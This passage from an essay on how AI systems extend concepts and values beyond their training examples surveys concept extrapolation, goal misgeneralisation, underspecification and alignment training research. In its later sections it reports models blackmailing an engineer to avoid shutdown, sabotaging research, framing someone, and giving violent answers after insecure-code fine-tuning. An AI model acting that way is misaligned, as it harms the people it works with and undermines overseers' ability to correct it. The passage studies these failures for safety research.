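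An AI could ask people which kind of case it faces, but the concept of asking properly can splinter too. *Value generalisation theory of change* considers what it would mean for an AI to rely on uncoerced feedback from a well-informed person. Holding a gun to someone's head is plainly coercion. But if your child were about to die and there were no time to explain, you would want the AI to tell you and press you to act, unless it had engineered the emergency or let it develop.

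When people's views about how to extend their own preferences become ambiguous, *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests that an AI might accept several extensions as possible, act on a cautious mixture of them, and stop expecting to learn which is correct. That is reasonable if no answer exists, but the AI would be giving up too soon if people have an answer that it has failed to understand.

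### Concepts that an AI cannot drop

In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (August 2026), Armstrong argues that values are harder to extend than facts. He calls the factual skill "empirical generalisation". An agent with this skill updates its features when its model splinters, so that it can still influence the world effectively. It may refine a feature or drop one that is no longer useful, as scientists refined the concept of heat but abandoned vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force. An AI whose goal is to avoid human suffering cannot drop "suffering" in the same way. If its new model describes the world in terms of quantum fields, it still has to work out which states of those fields count as suffering.

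*Value generalisation 2* gives another reason. A bad factual model makes predictions that fail, so its errors can be found and corrected, but nothing comparable happens if an AI extends the concept of "suffering" badly to new cases. Even if an AI had unlimited computing power and data and learned every fact, it would still have moral choices to make.

An agent whose only goal is prediction needs a better model, M′. An agent with values needs M′ and also a new reward function, R′, that preserves the purpose of the old one. This explains both Armstrong's claim that extending values is "strictly harder" and his less welcome conclusion that research on extending values will make AIs more capable, though he does not expect research on capabilities to help extend values. To get from "smiling" to "happiness", an AI must learn how smiles relate to hormones, brain activity and what people say about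 their feelings, and all of that is useful for other purposes.

People do give up parts of their values, which complicates the claim about dropping concepts. Few would want a modern AI to preserve everything that Homer meant by honour, and many would call the loss of some of it progress. *Value generalisation 2* requires only that "some concept or mix of concepts" continue to fill the old one's role. A successor to "suffering" could therefore differ a great deal from the original, but an AI could not delete the concept because it is no longer needed in physics. Honour is a harder case, because it is unclear whether it has a successor or has partly disappeared. An AI required to preserve every role might have kept some that people were right to abandon.

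Factual progress may also do something for values. Legg had pointed out that a machine surrounded by people needs their moral concepts to predict them, which gives it a factual reason to keep the concept of "suffering". In *Dialogue*, davidad says he believed until 2012 that a mind superhuman in every cognitive domain would also be superhuman at morality, and recent language models have moved him back towards that view. A commenter on *Value generalisation 2* said that factual and value generalisation are strongly correlated at present, but that the first does not guarantee the second. Armstrong agreed that there is no guarantee. He accepts that an AI might work out for itself how people would extend their values, but thinks this would be of no use unless the AI's own goals changed to match.

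## Methods for extending a concept beyond its examples

"Concept extrapolation" is Armstrong's term for deliberately extending a concept or goal from the narrow situation where it was defined to a more general one. People sometimes manage this with their own ideals. He told the podcast AXRP that one of his favourite examples is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The men who wrote the phrase did not intend women to vote, but he thinks the second idea follows fairly directly from the first. Since 2022 he and others have built learners that do a small part of concept extrapolation with pictures and video games.

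### Keeping rival concepts

Many concepts can fit the same labels, and an ordinary classifier finishes training with only one of them, determined by its inductive bias. Concept extrapolation methods postpone that choice. The learner finds several concepts that fit the labels, applies them all to unlabelled data from the new situation, and looks for cases where they disagree. It can then ask a person to label a disputed case, act in a way that does acceptably well under every candidate concept, or use some rule to choose a candidate itself.

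In 2022 Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published HappyFaces, a test of the first two steps that uses his example of faces with words written across them. In the labelled pictures, the word ("HAPPY" or "SAD") always matches the expression. The unlabelled pictures also include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". A program has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. It does not have to identify which one its trainers wanted, and it couldn't, because someone building software to read text might have supplied the same pictures.

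When training labels could refer to either the facial expressions in pictures or the words printed on them, a person can settle the question with one answer. If they classify a smiling face marked "SAD" as happy, the program can infer that the labels refer to expressions and reclassify every other picture accordingly.

### Which features count as separate

HappyFaces requires two classifiers because people see two features in the pictures. Armstrong explained on AXRP why the labels alone do not determine that number. Suppose each picture shows one handwritten digit above another, and the trainers label a zero above a zero "zero" and a one above a one "one". People notice a top digit and a bottom digit, but a program could classify the pictures equally well by the upper left curve of the top zero, or by any other fragment of either digit.

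If the unlabelled pictures include zeros above ones and ones above zeros, they are evidence that the top and bottom digits are separate features. If they instead include digits with the left half of a zero and the right half of a one, they are evidence that the left and right halves are separate features. The labelled pictures are the same in both cases, so the unlabelled ones determine which features count as separate.

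Whoever collects the unlabelled data therefore influences the concept without labelling anything. A large collection of photographs would probably include some statues, which a collection of office portraits would lack. The statues would give a model learning to recognise smiles evidence that something can be smile-shaped without being alive.

### The objective used by DivDis

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turned the procedure into a training method called DivDis. A single network has several outputs, called heads, and each head learns its own way of classifying. In their running example, the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head might learn to recognise the animal and another the background, and a picture of a cow in the desert would show which was which. Training minimises this sum:

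Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the i-th head. L_xent is large when a head misclassifies the labelled examples. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled examples, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. L_reg is large when the proportions of a head's predictions differ from those the trainers expect, which stops a head from differing from the others merely by labelling every example a camel. λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the terms.

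Minimising mutual information pushes the heads towards independent answers, which they would give if one relied on animals and the other on backgrounds. If the heads were instead rewarded for disagreeing, one could reverse another's answers on every unlabelled picture while relying on exactly the same feature. Minimising mutual information discourages this, because reversed answers can be predicted perfectly from the originals.

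After training, the method finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, obtains labels for them (16 in most of the experiments) and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. Sometimes a person can choose a head without new labels. In one experiment, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, and a map of the regions each head relied on showed that one used the digit and the other used the vehicle.

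In the hardest tests, the wrong feature predicted every label in the labelled data. One training set contained only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a method handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent, while a pair of networks trained separately scored 34.8 per cent. Training two networks separately doesn't help much here because both tend to learn the easier feature. On a large set of tumour images, DivDis scored 90.4 per cent on images from a hospital that had supplied none of the labelled data, and the best rival scored 86.7 per cent.

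The results were weaker on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where DivDis scored 55 per cent on the worst group. A rival method scored 81.1 per cent when its users tuned it with labels for the misleading feature, but 40.6 per cent without them. DivDis depends less on such labels than its rivals do, which is useful if nobody knows what the misleading feature is, but it doesn't reliably find the right concept.

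### How HappyFaces scores a method

HappyFaces varies the percentage of unlabelled pictures in which the face and word don't match, which Aligned AI calls the mix rate. The first of its two scores is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90 per cent of the test pictures right. The second is average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A score of 0.75 on this scale means little, because two copies of a classifier that only reads the word would get it. One copy would always be right about the word, and the other would be right about the expression half the time.

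Aligned AI compared DivDis with two versions of its own method, which it had not yet published. The best results it reported were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10 per cent and an average of 0.903.

DivDis tended to work best at a mix rate of about 50 per cent because its objective penalises mutual information between the classifiers. At a mix rate of 10 per cent, a perfect expression classifier and a perfect word classifier agree on about 90 per cent of the pictures. Their mutual information is about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1, so the objective penalises the pair even though both are correct. At 50 per cent, their mutual information is zero and the penalty disappears. Outside the benchmark, a new kind of case is likely to be rare when it first appears, so the mix rate is likely to be below 50 per cent.

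One reader of Aligned AI's announcement thought the HappyFaces task had more to do with sorting than with unfamiliar situations. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, use the labels to identify two of them, and build both classifiers from the result. The criticism seems fair, because HappyFaces tests whether a program can separate two features after seeing pictures in which they don't match, and its designers chose the features and supplied those pictures.

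### The coin at the end of the level

In a video game, a wrong concept shows up in what a player does. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test whether agents trained on some levels could cope with new ones. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to reach the only reward, a coin at the far right. A computer generates as many levels as the trainers want, and with enough practice the agents played nearly perfectly on all of them. But the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

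In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin at the end of the level, then moved the coin. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

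The failure was easy to fix once someone knew about it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and reported that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of a level collected coins anywhere in it. As with the marble statue in the smile example, a little variation of the right kind settled cases quite unlike the training examples. However, both fixes required someone to realise that the coin's position mattered and to give rewards on levels where it varied.

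In *CoinRun*, Armstrong and four colleagues tried to do without those rewards. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin somewhere else. It got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than a crude program that kept moving right and sometimes jumped, which got 55.50 per cent by bumping into coins on the way. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

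The researchers' own agent used ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). After the same kind of training, it explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving rewards, and saved pictures from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these with training pictures and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent then maximised the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at one picture representing each candidate and chose the coin, and the agent then practised in the new levels with that reward.

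| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Crude program that moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

The last agent beat the crude program by 16.2 percentage points, more than four times the standard agent's margin. In the level where the standard agent got stuck at the wall, the last agent turned back for the coin. It still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The paper gives no score for an agent trained with real rewards on such levels, so it is hard to say how much better the last agent could have done. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it arrived at exactly the two candidates that mattered.

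The prudent agent benefited from a game in which a single run can satisfy both candidates. Averaging would be a poor form of caution if the candidates competed for resources. Suppose an AI has 100 units to spend, and it takes 1 unit to make a video of a happy person and 10 units to make a real person happy. If the AI maximises the average of the two totals, it will spend all 100 units on videos. Armstrong has suggested maximising the sum of the two logarithms instead. The AI would then make 50 videos and make five real people happy, and it would keep spending half its resources on people however few units a video took. But people would get only a tenth of the resources if the AI also kept eight more mistaken candidates that each needed resources of their own, and they would get nothing if the intended concept were not among the candidates.

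### Asking, or keeping to familiar cases

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, had worked on both asking and caution before these experiments. Yudkowsky (2015) used the term "inductive ambiguity" for cases where more than one simple concept fits the data, even if some are much simpler than others. A system that could detect such ambiguity could use it to decide when to ask.

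In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) saw promise in an existing method, KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and classifies a case only if they all give it the same label. Otherwise it outputs a special symbol and a person supplies the label. Given the eight rules that fitted the smile examples, it would output the symbol for the marble statue, the bacterial colony and the molecular smiley. Each label would eliminate half of the remaining rules, so three labels would leave one.

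Under the right conditions, a KWIK learner makes a limited number of queries and no critical mistakes. But one of its hypotheses must be correct from the start, and in 2016 researchers had efficient algorithms only for simple cases, such as a small list of hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues thought the method needed significant work before highly capable systems could use it.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) compares two ways of handling unclear cases, using the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that detects ambiguity should notice that it is unclear whether cats are food, and ask. A robot with a "conservative" concept of food should err on the safe side and not cook the cat.

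*Conservative concept boundary*, an explanatory article on the website Arbital, gives the example of a learner who is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. The simplest rule that fits is "odd numbers", but it also admits numbers vastly larger than any of the examples. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is almost as simple and admits far less. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" admits even less, but a learner with that rule could never accept a new case. A conservative learner looks for a rule between these extremes that is both simple and narrow.

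*Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a 2015 post, attempts to make this precise with a machine that assembles burritos atom by atom. Let b(x) be the probability that ordinary cooking would produce burrito x, and f(x) the probability that the machine would. The post defines the machine's "bits of unnaturalness" as the base-2 logarithm of the largest value of f(x)/b(x) over all burritos.

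Suppose the machine can make only one in a thousand of the burritos that cooks make, and chooses among those with the same relative frequencies as the cooks. It is then a thousand times as likely as a cook to make any given one of them, a difference of about 10 bits. The expected harm from its burritos is therefore at most a thousand times that from the cooks' burritos. This limit holds for any kind of harm, so nobody has to list the poisons in advance.

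The drawback is that almost anything new looks unnatural. Even a harmless new way of cooking produces burritos that the old ways almost never produced, so the post warns that the system could end up unable to act. It also points out that a long series of burritos could be dangerous even if each one looked ordinary, because together they could carry a message.

A critic commenting on Arbital doubted that conservative concepts need separate work. The critic argued that if people have a procedure that can recognise a burrito given enough time, and use it to reward the AI, an AI able to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would earn its reward by making definite burritos. The critic thought the case hopeless if people have no such procedure and hope the AI will extend the concept correctly by itself. Happiness falls between the two, since people can judge many cases but not all.

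*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* applies the same caution to actions. It describes an agent, co-designed by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, that is reluctant to cause anything unprecedented. A single number controls how pessimistic the agent is. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting and is less likely to do better than a human. Hutter's co-designer was unsure how useful a sufficiently pessimistic agent would be.

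### Armstrong's plan of August 2026

These older methods begin with unlabelled cases or candidate concepts that somebody has supplied. In August 2026 Armstrong proposed a research programme on AIs that would do more of the work themselves. The AI would first recognise that it is outside its training distribution in a way that bears on values, and then work out which features should count in the decision. It would then decide, criticise its decision and repeat the process, also using outside feedback.

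The qualification about values is needed because almost every situation is new in some respect, and an AI that stopped for all of them would be useless. Armstrong thinks an AI with just this first ability would already be worth having, because it could stop and ask before doing damage.

Armstrong illustrates the choice of features with the story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. He gave Claude Fable 5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, a disguised version in which a listener grabs one of his "fellows", who is small, pale and a bit stupid, and argues that this fellow isn't a real human. The model answered that the fellow was human, and it mentioned Diogenes but not the possibility that the fellow was a chicken. Armstrong concedes that the wording was misleading, and plenty of people would have given the same answer. One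 trick question is weak evidence about what language models can do, but it shows how the description of a case can settle a moral question before any moral reasoning begins.

The programme is to start by choosing benchmarks, but Armstrong is now wary of them. Aligned AI had recreated the tank legend as a test, with the tank pictures taken on a cloudy day, and ACE separated tanks from darkness. Armstrong points out that a model trained on enough pictures of tanks and forests could pass the same test without extrapolating, because the test pictures would no longer be unfamiliar to it. He therefore wants to control what information and methods an algorithm may use. Such controls make sense for measuring extrapolation, but anyone who only needs to find tanks can train on more pictures instead. The programme therefore matters most if important cases will always remain outside the data. Armstrong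 expects that they will, since the world keeps producing situations that nobody had met a few years earlier.

He also believes that current language models lack the human ability to generalise in novel situations and are unlikely to develop it. The plan does not depend on this, and he says the research becomes more urgent if he is wrong, because AIs will then soon be good at extending facts whether or not anyone has worked out how to extend values.

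So far the programme has aims but no new experimental results. It may also be hard for outsiders to judge, because Armstrong prefers a company that could keep dangerous findings private. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, addresses the same problem. It calls for work on how training and inductive bias shape generalisation, and lists changed inputs as one reason a system that did well in training might act unsafely elsewhere.

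### A feature that nobody imagined

The hardest case for all of these methods is one in which nobody thought of the relevant feature and the unlabelled data do not contain it. Suppose a learner trained on HappyFaces has kept both the expression classifier and the word classifier, and then encounters a lifelike robot with a smile on its face and "HAPPY" written across it. Both classifiers label the robot happy, so a KWIK learner with only these two hypotheses would not ask about it, although most people would want it to. The KWIK guarantee doesn't apply, because "a smiling human being" was never among the learner's hypotheses.

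Adding more heads to DivDis wouldn't help much, because the method rewards heads only for disagreeing about the unlabelled pictures. None of those pictures shows a robot, so no head is rewarded for separating robots from people. The ACE agent succeeded under easier conditions, since the 50 levels it explored contained moved coins. If the coins had stayed at the end, exploring those levels would not have trained it to separate the coin from the wall.

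An AI that plans ahead might supply the missing data itself. Before it fills a city with smiling robots, it has to predict what the city would look like, and it could treat that prediction as another unlabelled case. Aligned AI hoped that a method could eventually detect an ambiguity from a single hypothetical picture like this. This would help with the molecular smiley, because an AI could hardly design one without representing its size and what it was made of. Those features would then be in the AI's model even if no human had thought of them. The AI would still have to work out that they matter to people and that thousands of other features in the same prediction don't. This is the second part of Armstrong's plan, and it remains unsolved.

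Armstrong is hopeful that the search would be short. He told AXRP that for an AI trained on videos of happy people, "make such videos" will always fit the data best, but "make people happy" should rank close behind, well ahead of anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He said he believed this strongly but had not proved it.

Conservative concepts do better in this case because they don't require anyone to name the feature. Ordinary human happiness is very unlikely to produce a molecular smiley, so a conservative learner would reject one without knowing why people object to it. But this works only if the difference shows up in the learner's measurements. A photograph of a realistic enough robot looks like an ordinary photograph of a smiling face, and a poisoned burrito can look identical to a safe one. The concept therefore has to cover the causes of the pictures as well as the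 pictures. A conservative concept would also exclude much that people might welcome, such as happiness from a new medical treatment or the happiness of someone living on Mars.

An AI that notices the ambiguity may still find it hard to ask about. The HappyFaces program can show someone a picture, but a reader of Armstrong's work pointed out that an advanced AI may have no picture to show for two abstract concepts. The AI could use its intelligence to find a good way of asking, but only if it already wanted to know what people meant, in which case asking would no longer safeguard against wrong motives. People also may not have an answer, however good the question. Armstrong doubts, for example, that "liberty" has one correct extension.

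## What trained networks learn when the examples are ambiguous

Armstrong's methods are worth the trouble only if networks often learn the wrong concept from ordinary training. The CoinRun agents show that this can happen, but their trainers had put the coin in the same place in every level, and the tank detector that relied on the weather probably never existed. In 2008, neither Yudkowsky nor his critics had much evidence about what large networks learn from ambiguous examples. Researchers have since collected a good deal, first from image classifiers and more recently from language models, where the concept is usually good conduct rather than smiles.

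### Fifty networks with the same test score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure "underspecified" if it could produce many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out examples from the training source. This is a stronger condition than underdetermination, which requires only that several concepts fit the examples. The learner's inductive bias may still favour one of them so strongly that training always produces it, and then the procedure is not underspecified.

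Their simplest case is the standard model of an epidemic, which involves no neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts determine the growth rate but not β or D individually. If the rate is 0.2 a day, both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 fit the counts. The first pair leads to a peak at which about 30 per cent of the population is infected at once, and the second to a peak below 5 per cent. A program that fits the model to the counts will report one pair, and which one depends on the value of D it happened to start from.

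D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

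This is a stronger form of Yudkowsky's point. The photographs, the labels and the design of the network together did not determine how it would classify a pixelated dog, because the classification also depended on an arbitrarily chosen seed.

But the study also gives some support to Hibbard, who expected better learners to make fewer such mistakes. The researchers repeated the test with 30 copies of a larger network first trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. These averaged 55.5 per cent on the pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. On pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers about half the time, and two copies of the larger network about a quarter of the time. The larger network's copies varied more than ResNet-50's on low-contrast pictures, but more capability and more data mostly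 brought the copies closer to one another and to the right answer.

### Ink marks, snow and gender

A network may also do well in training by relying on a cue its trainers never meant it to use, which researchers call shortcut learning. D'Amour and colleagues cite a case, reported by Winkler and others in 2019, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks would be missing in real use, where the network was supposed to help doctors judge whether a lesion was cancerous.

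The examples in this case were not strictly ambiguous, because the labels fit the wrong concept better than the right one. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph didn't show, so the ink carried information that the lesion itself did not, and a network that ignored it would have scored worse. This is awkward for the view that greater capability fixes such mistakes, because a better learner of those labels would have relied on the ink more. Legg could reply that the network was trained only on pictures, and that a system also trained on text about surgery would have learned what the ink was for. That is true, but training on these labels would still have rewarded the system for using the ink.

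The best-known example of a shortcut, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, is much weaker evidence because Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin made it bad on purpose. In 2016, they trained it on pictures chosen so that the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. They wanted to find out whether people would notice the fault once they saw an explanation of the classifier's decisions.

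Networks trained on ambiguous examples do not always learn a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are, again varying only the seeds. The versions' scores matched people's about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. In some versions these ratings followed the real proportion of women in each profession fairly closely (a correlation of 0.7), and in others only loosely (0.3). A developer could therefore have picked a version that relied less on gender, but only if they had thought to test for it.

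### From insecure code to threats

Legg had in mind a machine that had learned from a vast range of sources, so image classifiers are not a fair test of his claim. Language models come much closer. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which includes a great deal about how people judge one another. Its developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of what they want. Fine-tuning raises Yudkowsky's problem of learning from examples, but the model already has most human concepts when it starts.

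In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes. The models then gave disturbing answers to unrelated, open-ended questions about power, harm and society. The researchers named this "emergent misalignment", where "misaligned" means behaving contrary to what the developers intend. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that a model misaligned in this way may still refuse a direct request for something harmful, unlike a model that a user has tricked into ignoring its restrictions.

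In an example from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 completed a sentence with "end the friendship" after fine-tuning on secure code. After fine-tuning on insecure code, its completion was to track the person down "and confront them with a gun".

Most answers were not misaligned. Betley and colleagues' headline figure was 20 per cent misaligned answers, but it came from eight questions they had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The fairer estimate is 6 per cent, from 48 questions they had registered in advance. Fine-tuning of any kind also does some damage. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a finding that even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 per cent in one class of models, so the right comparison is with the same model after training on secure code.

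The effect has been replicated. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares versions of four models, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen series, trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. It reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations have also produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A very small add-on that can change the model's calculations in only a single direction was enough to produce it.

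The insecure code fits at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "behave badly", and the labels don't indicate which one the trainers meant. Yudkowsky can fairly count this as a case of a learner generalizing far beyond its examples.

I think Hibbard and Legg have the better claim to it, though.

A security hole and a threat with a gun have almost nothing in common as text, but by human standards both are things a decent person wouldn't do. A model that generalizes from one to the other already has something like the human category of bad behaviour, and uses it to extend a narrow set of examples. In 2008 Yudkowsky doubted that a learner without human values would have a reason to group things that way. But threats and bad advice are familiar kinds of badness that people have written about at length, so we can infer little from this evidence about cases as strange as a molecular smiley.

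### What the earlier training contributes

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and change in no other way. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for this result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by varying the learning schedule for one narrow dataset. They found no strong run that fitted the examples equally well and kept the model better aligned elsewhere. The model's internal activity on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning also predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

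Much of the bias towards the broad reading therefore seems to be in place before training on the first example of insecure code. The short fine-tuning also suggests this. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, it consists of 5,400 examples and 43 rounds of adjustment, which is hardly enough for a model to form a new concept of bad behaviour, though it may be enough to make the model act on one it already has. However, Zhang and colleagues' search was limited, and other researchers have tried to keep the change narrow by penalising answers that drift from the original model's.

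If the bias comes from earlier training, changing that training should change what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a stage between a model's general training and its fine-tuning. In this stage, they trained the model on synthetic documents discussing its "Model Spec", a description of how its developers want it to behave. Two models trained on documents about different specifications had different values after identical fine-tuning.

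This is a very clear case of underdetermination, since the fine-tuning examples were the same and the models extended them differently. But it also weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion. He described trainers whose concept reached the learner only through its effect on the labels. The trainers here could also describe the concept in ordinary prose, and the description affected how the model interpreted the labels. This is close to the deliberate choice Armstrong wants about how a concept should extend, although here people make the choice before the new cases arrive.

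### Training on reasons

Anthropic faced this problem in practice. Its earlier research had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how they tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three dilemmas that gave it the opportunity.

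The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of generating about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the tests and training the model on responses in which the assistant always resisted the temptation to misbehave. For a second dataset, they added instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, then removed the instructions before training and kept the more thoughtful responses. In a third dataset, the dilemma belonged to the user rather than the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a careful answer.

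| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning as well | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

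The drop from 15 to 3 per cent is the most telling comparison. The assistant does the right thing every time in both datasets, so anyone who recorded only its actions would label the two sets identically. The datasets differ in the reasoning the assistant gives. The drop therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that labels carry information only about what affected them. It also shows that trainers can easily supply what the labels leave out.

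Training on cases like the tests lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the tests, but not in a separate, broader automated audit. Training on the advice dataset gave better results in that audit, although the dataset was less than a twentieth the size of the largest set of dilemmas. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on dilemmas like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include such dilemmas. A developer who trains on cases like the test also can no longer use the test as evidence of how the model behaves in other situations.

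Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. In those examples, being a chat assistant and behaving well always went together. They suggest that when the model had to act on its own, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. A result from the research sabotage test fits this explanation well, since the model misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. The model had apparently learned, in part, how Claude behaves rather than how any AI in its position should behave.

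Changing the model's expectations about AIs helped too. The researchers trained it on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories had not been written to target blackmail.

Yudkowsky's side can point out that thousands of correct examples close to the test taught the model surprisingly little. Hibbard's side can answer that 3 million tokens of good advice fixed most of the problem and carried over to different kinds of situation. Claude Sonnet 4 produced much of that advice by revising its own answers to fit the constitution. Without that revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of 1. So the model could already recognise better answers when given the relevant text. But hardly anyone disputes that an AI shouldn't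 blackmail engineers, so these tests can't show how a model would extend a concept where people have no settled answer. The researchers also say they don't fully understand why the documents work, and that their tests may miss other circumstances in which Claude would do harm.

### How far good behaviour spreads

If bad behaviour learned from narrow training can spread, good behaviour might as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They used reinforcement, as Hibbard had proposed, and rewarded a model for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in conversations that made up a small part of its training. The model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception and of cheating on tasks, than one that had the same amount of training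 without those conversations.

In a narrower experiment, all the conversations about beneficial traits concerned health, and the model still improved on tests unrelated to health. When the researchers instead left out conversations about health and science, the model still improved on health tests. This is the opposite of emergent misalignment, and perhaps the best evidence so far for Hibbard's general idea. A sceptic could object that the developers chose both the traits and the tests, and that people already know what honest medical advice looks like.

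Another OpenAI experiment, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), had a much less encouraging result. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs face a choice and act well. They trained a second copy on documents in which AIs act badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good AIs scored best and the copy trained on bad AIs scored worst. In most tests of conversation, those two copies scored about the same, and in one the copy trained on bad AIs behaved better. When the copies worked as agents, the researchers found no significant difference among the three on average.

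This is hard to reconcile with the success of Anthropic's stories, but the two experiments used different documents, models and subsequent training, and it isn't clear which difference mattered. The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because blackmail, the test on which Anthropic reported its drop from 65 to 19 per cent, was one of the few on which OpenAI's documents about good AIs helped.

When developers can measure a failure well, they can often find a remedy that also works in new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up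 to eight hours each. However, all ten failures already had public benchmarks, so someone had noticed them and worked out how to recognise them.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, gave a gloomier assessment. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and the team spends much of its time investigating cases where training failed. But it comes from the company that produced *Teaching Claude Why* seven months earlier, which is a good reason not to treat the advice dataset as a general solution.

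### What the examples carry unseen

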